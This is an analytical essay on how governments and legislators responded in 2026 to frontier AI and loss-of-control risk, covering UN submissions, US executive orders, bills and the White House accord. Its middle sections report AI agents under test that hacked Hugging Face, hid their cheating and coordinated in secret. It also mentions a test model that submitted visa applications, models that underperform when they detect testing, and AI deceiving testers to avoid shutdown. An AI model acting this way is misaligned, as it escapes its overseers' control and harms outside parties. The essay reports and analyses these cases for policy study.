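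The G7 leaders' only written conclusions about frontier AI are in one paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They cited the "rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models and asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities, including the effects on productivity and labor markets. They also asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information.

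Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, went somewhat further. He said democracies had to regulate frontier models better and planned a ministerial meeting in September to work on common standards. The danger he described was that authoritarian regimes or people who threaten cybersecurity might obtain such models. A government can worry about this and still assume that whoever has a model controls it.

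G7 leaders considered rapidly improving AI important enough to give their finance ministers and cyber experts new tasks, but neither they nor their digital ministers mentioned loss of control in these texts. Whether the G7 excluded powerful AI therefore depends on whether the term refers to the capabilities or to the possibility that people might be unable to control them.

### 1,534 submissions to the United Nations

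The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7. In the preceding months, the organizers asked governments, companies, academics and campaigners for written submissions. Segerie's think tank searched all 1,534 for particular words. A reader of his post then had Anthropic's Claude check every submission for loss of control or similar concerns, and Segerie replied with a third count.

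| What was counted | Method | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Exact words | 518 | 34% |
| Biological risk | Exact words | 32 | 2% |
| "superintelligence" | Exact words | 15 | 1% |
| "artificial general intelligence" | Exact words | 15 | 1% |
| "takeover" | Exact words | 1 | 0.1% |
| Loss of control or similar concerns | AI model reads every submission | 108 | 7% |
| "AI pursuing its own goals" | Segerie's own tagging tool | 64 | 4% |
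| Extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence | Segerie reads those 64 with an AI model | 9 or 10 | 0.6% |

#### How the method changes the answer

Exact-string matching searches for a fixed sequence of characters and ignores meaning. It takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it and get the same result, but it misses everyone who makes the same point in other words. DTx, a Portuguese organization, warned of AI that reaches a "superintelligent level" and that people can no longer control. A search for "superintelligence" does not find that phrase because the last letters differ. MIRI wrote about systems that "act in ways their developers cannot reliably predict, audit, or correct", which describes loss of control without using any of the search terms.

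The choice of search terms also favored some subjects. In an ordinary text search, "cyber" matches "cybersecurity", "cyberattack" and "cyberbullying", while "artificial general intelligence" doesn't match "AGI". Comparing 518 with 15 therefore exaggerates the gap between the two subjects, though correcting for this probably wouldn't close it.

A word search can also overcount expressions of concern. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson (2026) asked for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat", but a search for "existential threat" would count her response as raising the alarm. She did offer something of an argument, which is that AI is a designed artifact and usually a product, so the law should hold people accountable for it.

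Other submissions are hard to classify by any method. *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), lists "loss of control in high-stakes contexts" beside accidents and malicious use as a source of large-scale harm. A search for "loss of control" would find this, but the phrase could refer to a hospital system that nobody is supervising properly. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) complained of an "ungoverned transfer of autonomy from humans" to AI systems, which sounds like passive loss of control, but no obvious search term would find it.

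An AI model can handle cases like these, but it has to make judgments, and someone else's model may judge differently. The reader's 108 submissions and Segerie's 64 come from similar questions about the same documents. Nobody has published a check of either list against a human reading of a sample, which would show how often the models were wrong.

Segerie accepted that his search for "takeover" had been too narrow but defended his statement that fewer than 1 percent of submissions mention existential risk explicitly. He is right that loss of control and existential risk are different, but he looked for existential language only in the 64 submissions that his own tool had tagged. At least 44 of the reader's 108 were not among them. His figure of nine or ten is therefore best read as a minimum, and the total would pass 1 percent if six or seven of the submissions he missed were explicit about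 extinction or something comparable.

The share of submissions that took the subject seriously was 0.1 percent, 0.6 percent or 7 percent, depending on the question. The 0.1 percent figure applies only to the word "takeover". The 7 percent figure is the most relevant to whether people in this forum raised loss of control at all. Those who did included organizations with official standing. According to the reader's model, the African Union warned that AI might deceive its testers to avoid being shut down.

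#### What silence meant here

The reader's model classified fewer than 1 percent of submissions as mentioning loss of control skeptically or neutrally. More than nine in ten didn't mention it at all. The subject appears to have been omitted rather than considered and rejected, since rejection would have left some trace in the submissions.

But the form asked people what would make the Dialogue a success, in at most 300 words, rather than which risks worried them. It also invited them to choose up to four priorities from a list and explain them briefly. Someone who worried about both extinction and internet access in rural schools might have written only about the schools. Segerie thinks self-censorship explains much of the silence, and he knows of one joint submission whose signatories privately feared catastrophe but named no risk. Self-censorship can't be the whole explanation, though.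 According to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and many of these organizations probably had other concerns to begin with.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that most groups ranked safety as their first priority. Only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and skills. Because only 7 percent of submissions raised loss of control, most respondents must have meant something else by safety.

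### What delegates heard in Geneva

The governments that met in July very likely knew about warnings of catastrophic harm from AI. The UN's own scientific panel, which has 40 members and Bengio as co-chair, had issued one a few days earlier, according to UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*. The panel thought malicious users might cause such harm, but that AI might also do so "on its own", which covers loss of control. The UN's news service put "catastrophic harm" in the headline of its preview, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Kawamori, 2026).

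Tanner and colleagues report that the panel presented its findings to the full meeting. One finding was that methods for reliably controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' abilities. The panel also warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared this would politicize the science.

More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The two diplomats who chaired the meeting, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

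- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
- the gap between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular
- the need for international cooperation

None of the listed agreements mentions loss of control. Delegates may have discussed it and failed to agree, since a list of agreements leaves out anything that even a few large countries dispute. Kingdon's theory suggests another explanation, that the panel had given governments a problem without a proposal, and 163 delegations would struggle to develop one in two days. They can take up the subject again in New York in May 2027.

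### Institutions that planned for powerful AI

Outside the summits, several established institutions have examined what powerful AI might mean. Before the Bletchley summit, Britain's Government Office for Science drew up five scenarios for 2030 so that officials could test policies against them. In one, a company releases a system it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. In another, AI falls short of expectations. The government used the scenarios in its discussion paper on future risks for the summit, so the work reached policymakers.

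In early 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that advises its members on economic policy, published four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates. In the fastest scenario, AI matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks by 2030. The OECD considered all four plausible. It did not predict powerful AI, but a government that accepted its conclusion would have to plan for more than modest improvements to today's tools.

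Think tanks have done similar work. The Centre for Future Generations, in Brussels, wrote five scenarios that run from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid takeoff. The Canadian think tank CIGI held a workshop on what advanced AI could mean for national security, and in its UN submission it warned that loss of control "could even pose an extinction risk to humanity". The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, has a project on AGI. These are respectable institutions, so established think tanks have not, as a group, refused to consider the subject.

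Decisions that this work changed are harder to find. The G7 ministers' declaration in May is a fair test, because the ministers relied heavily on the OECD. They cited its research on open AI models, its classification of how small firms adopt AI and its work on public procurement, but not its scenarios. They promised to prepare workers for "the transformation of certain professions with AI", without considering that AI might be able to do most professional work within four years.

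## April to December 2026, what incidents changed in government

Scenario papers had changed few government decisions before April 2026, when a product announcement soon led to several changes. On April 7, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of severe, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent of them were still unpatched.

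Officials reacted first to the threat of cyberattack. Within days, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned bank chiefs about the model, according to press reports that lawmakers later cited. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that the two companies gave a House committee's staff separate classified briefings, partly on what the newest models meant for critical infrastructure. Kingdon's theory would predict this, because governments already had cybersecurity agencies and knew what a solution looked like, while nobody had a comparable fix for loss of control.

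The House roundtable on April 16, where Eli Crane asked about "engineering our own destruction", also covered other concerns. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members he didn't think AI was "going to kill us". But he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work. Other members worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornographic images, and energy use. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might block lethal military action on moral grounds. That is a kind of control problem, since the system would refuse to do what its operators wanted.

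Eric Burlison opened the meeting by comparing one company's automated factories to *Star Trek*, and later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. This makes his place on zroe1's list of members who take AGI seriously look even more doubtful. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would act before "the house is on fire".

### Two letters on May 13

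Four weeks later, House members led by Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The copy from the Office of Rep. Latta (2026) has 35 signatures, 19 from Republicans and 16 from Democrats. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) counted 32.

Most of the letter is about software security. The members wanted a plan for handling a large number of reports about flaws, help for organizations that had to install fixes, and early access to the new models for trusted defenders. But they also wrote that the lesson of Mythos was "not limited to cybersecurity", and that general-purpose models might gain new abilities in weapons research and AI research before federal agencies had time to adjust.

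The sixth of their seven requests was for a way to detect sudden jumps in capability in three areas: hacking, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI research and development. The third included the ability to develop successor models, which they said could "materially shorten the time government and industry have to respond". In *AI 2027*, AI-built successors are the route to superintelligence. The signatories were therefore asking the White House to watch for one of the main paths to powerful AI, although they never used the terms AGI or superintelligence. They also wrote that agencies should be ready "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance", wording that members with very different forecasts could sign.

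Their list of emergencies was narrower, covering theft of a model, unauthorized access, copying by a rival, foreign or freely available models with similar hacking abilities, and an American release without adequate safeguards. In all of these, the danger comes from who has the model or how they release it. None involves a model acting against its developer's wishes, which OpenAI had to deal with two months later. The letter also adds fewer than 35 names to the earlier counts of legislators, because Ted Lieu, Bill Foster, Don Beyer, Nathaniel Moran, Raja Krishnamoorthi and others had already shown an interest in the subject.

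Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, went much further in a letter to five senior officials on the same day. In the letter, published as *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he described superintelligence as AI that can do anything a human can do "but much, much better", and wrote that it was unresolved whether people could keep such systems under control. He asked how the government would assess loss of control and automated AI research, whether companies should have to report a model's attempt to copy itself out of their systems, and what officials might need to know before a company released a model to anyone.

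He also wrote that AI able to outperform humans at AI research was potentially the most important threshold anyone had identified, and that America "must reach this threshold before the PRC". He didn't explain how the country could hurry toward it while questions about control remained open. Still, he was a conservative Republican discussing powerful AI directly and asking specific questions about it.

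### The executive order of June 2

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on May 21 but canceled the event. According to PBS, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He had reportedly taken calls from technology executives and from David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed a revised order on June 2.

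The order told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework by August 1. A participating developer gives the government access to a new model for up to 30 days. The developer can then give selected partners early access so they can strengthen critical infrastructure before a wider release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. The order also set up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information and told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for illegal hacking, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

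The 30 days give the government time for review but not a veto. Both versions of the text rule out mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out, although some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The order also did not define the "covered frontier models" it applies to, according to Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review*.

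Even so, people in Washington saw it as a defeat for Sacks, who had tried to stop it. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* lists the winners as Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who had revived the order after Trump pulled it. Dean Ball called the result "a fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration, but he thought the order was a mistake because it was a step toward licensing and because officials were classifying the details of a supposedly voluntary system.

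His first concern looks reasonable in hindsight. Later in June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models. By December, Transformer's writers thought a bill requiring approval before every release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing.

The order's largest gap is the period before a company offers a model to anyone outside. Dave Kasten, another commentator Transformer quotes, thought 30 days was a reasonable compromise but pointed out that Anthropic's staff had used Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it. A company that automated its own research would do so with internal models, so the review could miss the development the House members had asked Cairncross to watch for. The order was a response to what Mythos could do to banks and power stations, and its review begins too late to give much warning of powerful AI.

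The public could not see how the framework worked either. In August, a group of senators asked the administration for a clear public framework on access to models (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The White House had shared an outline with a few companies, and LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked it to publish the rest. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

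### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than a thousand agents took part, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. They were looking for answers to a task OpenAI had set them, and they tried to hide their cheating and coordination. Common Dreams quotes a *Washington Post* account in which the agents set up a secret message board and OpenAI worked out what had happened only after the attack. Anthropic then reported three cases of its own, which it had failed to detect for months, and Meta disclosed a similar incident.

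Nobody had ordered these cyberattacks, so even an official who cared only about hacking now had to ask why the models had ignored their instructions. The incidents fall well short of loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because the companies could regain control without extreme cost. Most would probably count as deviations under *The Loss of Control Playbook*.

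The first congressional responses treated the breaches as a security failure. In August, 51 House Democrats signed two letters demanding explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Mike Johnson for immediate hearings with the companies' chief executives. They called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and mentioned hospitals, banks and mass unemployment, but not superintelligence. Less than a month later, Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the letter, was sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligence.

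### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he had left Anthropic because he no longer thought anyone could develop the technology safely. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

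Two days later, Rozen reported for Reuters that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, and that it included comments from lawmakers who "do not often forcefully engage" in debates about AI. Democrats led the response, and fewer Republicans joined them. Rozen names eight lawmakers but does not say how many others commented.

| Lawmaker | Response that week |
|---|---|
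| Ted Cruz (Republican, Texas) | Pointed to legislation he was working on to address AI's "catastrophic risks" |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) | Said Congress could not ignore "the realities of AI" |
| Anna Paulina Luna (Republican, Florida) | Asked the speaker for a special session on AI |
| Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) | Sent OpenAI questions about the Hugging Face attack |
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) | Asked Sam Altman about agents evading safeguards |
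| Patty Murray (Democrat, Washington) | Called for new AI rules |
| Chris Murphy (Democrat, Connecticut) | Called for new AI rules |
| Mark Kelly (Democrat, Arizona) | Said Washington "needs to wake up" |

Hawley, Blumenthal and Moran had been discussing powerful AI for at least a year, so Murray and Luna are better examples of lawmakers new to the subject. Murray matters because she is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that funds federal agencies. The table also shows that lawmakers understood the same warning differently. Coxon had warned about extinction, but the two formal letters were about breaches that had already happened. The reason may have been practical, since a senator can demand documents about a breach more easily than about a forecast.

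Coxon's warning mostly repeated what William Saunders and others had told the Senate in 2024, but it came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when lawmakers had a concrete reason to doubt that companies could control their models. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency", and *Scoop* (Solender, 2026) describes a letter urging Johnson to cancel the House recess. Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing for both parties with speakers including Geoffrey Hinton.

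LaCasse reports that people familiar with Senate negotiations said Coxon's resignation had also largely motivated a bipartisan safety bill that Cruz was preparing with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. But Rozen notes that Thune had already said in July that the bill had long been in preparation, so the resignation can at most have sped it up.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

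Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, and released the details on September 23. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The bill described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Work on the most advanced AI below that level would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy those systems. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Rep. Greg Casar said was the penalty for building a nuclear weapon without authorization. A company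 that illegally built superintelligence could lose the right to do business.

The first half of the definition is hard to apply because a regulator would have to decide whose ability a system must exceed, and at which tasks. Models already exceed most people at many cognitive tasks, and on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, might be powerful enough to count as AGI. The second half is closer to what the sponsors fear, but it would be hard to test for because a model might perform worse when it detects a test.

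Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill had much less support in Congress, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled both chambers. Even if Democrats passed it in 2027, they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

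On the day of the announcement, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a much smaller bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for organizations that use AI agents. Both bills respond to the same breaches, but only the Sanders-Casar bill depends on powerful AI being possible.

### Hearings not held and bills not passed

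Critics thought Congress was still ignoring the subject. In a second Common Dreams article, Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise said that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and was prioritizing a bill on college sports. Senate committees often announce hearings only a week or so ahead, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The journalist Eric Michael Garcia complained of "almost zero hearings" on what AI could do to security, privacy and employment, but gave no count. JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen made the stronger point that all existing federal protections were voluntary.

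The record on legislation supports Branch. In early June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required regular outside audits of leading developers and given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. Many safety groups opposed the draft because it would also have blocked, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. Transformer reported that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and that Republican leaders were skeptical too. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on the bill on testing advanced models that they had introduced a year earlier, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

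Some of the disagreement was about whether the alarm was justified. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws. They suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because the companies were spending so much money.

Segerie reported that some of the officials he met after the Mythos announcement still suspected hype. That suspicion was fair in April, when nearly everything known about the model came from the company selling it and even the main US civilian cybersecurity agency reportedly lacked access. It was harder to defend by June, because the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos in offensive operations and was unlikely to use a model that didn't work.

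### The White House adopts the word

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
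2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor assesses it independently.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system.

The companies also agreed to make sure their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. This commitment goes further than June's order because it covers the period before release and treats the model itself as a possible source of danger. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

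The same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says in its heading that he was inaugurating "The Era of Super Intelligence". In July 2025 his administration had published an AI strategy that never used the new term. Now officials had to use it for everything from Mythos to a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms. The change gives almost no evidence of whether they expected AI to surpass people. It also makes word counts of US government documents useless for measuring attention to AI far beyond human ability, and leaves agencies without a separate official word for it.

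The new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, is better evidence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reports that it answers to Trump and Wiles. Trump's announcement, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), put American leadership first and added that the group would protect Americans' interests.

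At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reporting, but they did not discuss new laws or rules. Six months after Mythos, the administration was therefore treating the control of AI models as a separate subject, but it had not decided what to require.

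On December 3, the White House published dates for the accord's promises. The six companies agreed to set up their internal teams, hire auditors and publish a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, they would have minimum standards in place and aim to hold a board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

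### After the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027, which changes who can call hearings. The result doesn't show that voters chose them because of AI. Foster and Lieu want a House select committee on AI with subpoena power, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it before the election. Democrats on committees that already oversee AI may resist giving up part of their work. Later in November, leading Democrats demanded new restrictions after reports of safety alarms inside AI companies, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026).

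By December 4 there were three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the June draft, none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
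|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Lets the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organizations | Requires a license before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organizations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

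The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with powerful AI. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which would close the gap Kasten identified in June. The regulator could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Beyer, Jacobs and Trahan had all signed the May letter asking the White House to monitor such research, and seven months later two of them proposed letting the government stop it. However, the draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

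### Britain, the European Union and China

The other major governments changed less. Britain kept its AI Security Institute, but ministers rejected the September call from MPs and peers to ban superintelligence.

The European Union already has a code of practice that covers loss of control, so it has more law on the subject than the United States does federally. But in May the European Parliament agreed to weaken and delay the EU's AI rules, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The European Commission then appointed a scientific panel of 60 members, including Yoshua Bengio, to help enforce the rules.

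Evidence is scarcest for China. In June its government extended trade secret protection to data and algorithms, a measure against theft that does not directly affect whether people can control AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, so its signature is poor evidence of what its officials concluded from the incidents of 2026.

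## Why policy professionals stayed silent or disagreed

Governments responded to AI-enabled hacking in 2026 much faster than to loss of control, although people had been warning them about loss of control since at least 2014. Officials may never have heard the warnings, or the people who believed them may have kept quiet. Experts may have considered the warnings and disagreed, or officials may have accepted them but had little reason to act. The remedy depends on the cause, since a briefing might help an official who has never heard the warnings but would not help one who has already rejected them.

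### Ignorance

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie argues that ignorance is one explanation. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He bases this on his own meetings, mainly in European and international institutions, and says he knows less about the United States. He can't have met most of these people, and he cites no survey of them.

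His indirect evidence is that very few people are having such conversations. By his figures, about 500 people work on AI safety outside technical research, and only about a fifth of them spend their time approaching officials. He estimates that perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about AI safety. Colleagues often told him that an institution was "already covered", but he would then find that one person had given one talk there in 2023. He believes that CeSIA was the first organization to present on loss of control at three major international institutions, always in private.

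He also cites a count of the European Commission's 97 senior-level meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. This is weaker evidence that officials were ignorant about AGI than that they were ignorant about loss of control, because the heads of AI companies often talk about AGI. Von der Leyen relied partly on their statements when she forecast human-like reasoning by 2026.

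Officials can also learn about a subject without a meeting. Vance had read *AI 2027*, and the National Science and Technology Council described the extinction argument fairly in 2016. Ignorance therefore explains little of the White House's silence or disagreement. It is a better explanation for legislators and their staff, since Green-Lowe and ControlAI both kept meeting people in those offices who had never heard the argument.

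The Mythos announcement gave officials a lot of new information, and Segerie reports that it changed their views on cyberattacks but not on loss of control. He thinks one exposure is rarely enough to change minds, and cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known methods, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. But ControlAI's Gabriel Alfour says that in his experience persuasion is "literally the easiest step", because politicians care about extinction as soon as somebody tells them about it.

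Both men may be right about the people they met. ControlAI mostly briefed legislators, who could sign a statement and go back to their other work, while Segerie often met ministers' advisers, who would have had to turn their concern into policy.

### Self-censorship

Alfour (2026) blames other experts for much of the ignorance he found. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, he recalls that many of them told him before the campaign that extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation were too far outside the Overton window for politicians. Some advised him to work on "current issues" instead. He argues that people who fear extinction from AI keep finding respectable alternatives to saying so, such as testing models or writing policy papers that leave extinction out, a pattern he calls "the Spectre". He thinks policy groups shouldn't worry about the Overton window until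 they have told lawmakers about the risk.

More than 100 politicians signed ControlAI's statement, so the experts were wrong on that point, although signing is much easier than passing binding rules. Alfour also doesn't name the experts, so nobody can check exactly what they predicted. Model testing is a poor example of avoidance, because Segerie uses a paper on misbehaving models in all his presentations to policymakers and considers it the best demonstration of the danger.

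Segerie does agree that believers censor themselves, and he includes himself. When CeSIA redesigned its website, someone convinced the staff to remove the page about AI's risks. Removing it made the organization look "a bit more institutional", but he now thinks it was a mistake. A reader told him that a government staffer who checked the site after a briefing would conclude that the risk couldn't be real, since CeSIA would surely have mentioned it if it were. Segerie replied that restoring the material was on his list but not a priority, because 99 percent of CeSIA's impact came from its other work.

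His larger example is a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organizations. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines", meaning internationally agreed limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviors of AI. Their submission referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" but didn't name any, not even cyberattacks. The drafters wanted it to gain them access to policymakers, and they worried that senior officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole document. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, asked the others to name the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own.

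These cases are good evidence that self-censorship happens, because Segerie was there and one of them embarrasses him. They don't show how common it is. He says that almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss existential risk freely with him obscure it in public, but he doesn't name them or say how many there are.

#### The case for an acceptable first request

Segerie has also defended a milder form of this caution. In *The Invisible Side of AI Governance*, published in June 2026, he describes "the bazooka", an approach in which an adviser delivers an urgent message regardless of what the official wants to discuss. It may work in a parliament, where an adviser who alienates one member can try hundreds of others, but it is riskier in a government where three or four people decide AI policy and all know one another.

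The adviser can instead be a "useful assistant", who finds out what the official is working on that month and writes a short note about it. The note suggests measures that carry no political risk, perhaps because another official document already uses the same language. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the adviser's real concern. CeSIA used this approach when it worked on the reporting questions for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that asks companies to disclose how they manage risk. It helped add questions about whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable. Officials could accept these questions without holding any view on extinction.

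The approach only works if the adviser eventually raises the real concern. Segerie concedes that an adviser who never does so risks becoming a sycophant. One of his readers, who works in the same French policy circles, thought advisers had an incentive to stay silent, because a trusted adviser could lose their position by raising something unwelcome. The reader added that private work escapes criticism, so nobody corrects it when it is bad. Segerie also takes seriously Alfour's related objection that when an official document adopts an adviser's wording, this may show only that the wording was already acceptable.

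Skeptics hold back too. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, reports that people who raised doubts about AGI in the policy discussions he attended apologized for sounding like skeptics and insisted they weren't. He thinks lawmakers and journalists have found talk of existential risk more persuasive than the skeptical view, partly because science fiction prepared them for it. His account and Segerie's are compatible if people in each setting defer to what seems to be the majority view, which would be a form of reputational herding. His account also means that when everyone in a discussion takes AGI for granted, this is weak evidence that they all believe in it.

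### The case against planning for powerful AI

Some experts avoided the subject of powerful AI because they had considered the arguments about it and disagreed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed version of their case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

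They begin by distinguishing between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use those products. Methods can improve quickly while use spreads slowly. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers to benefit. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

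Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of the signals it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help catch sepsis early. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

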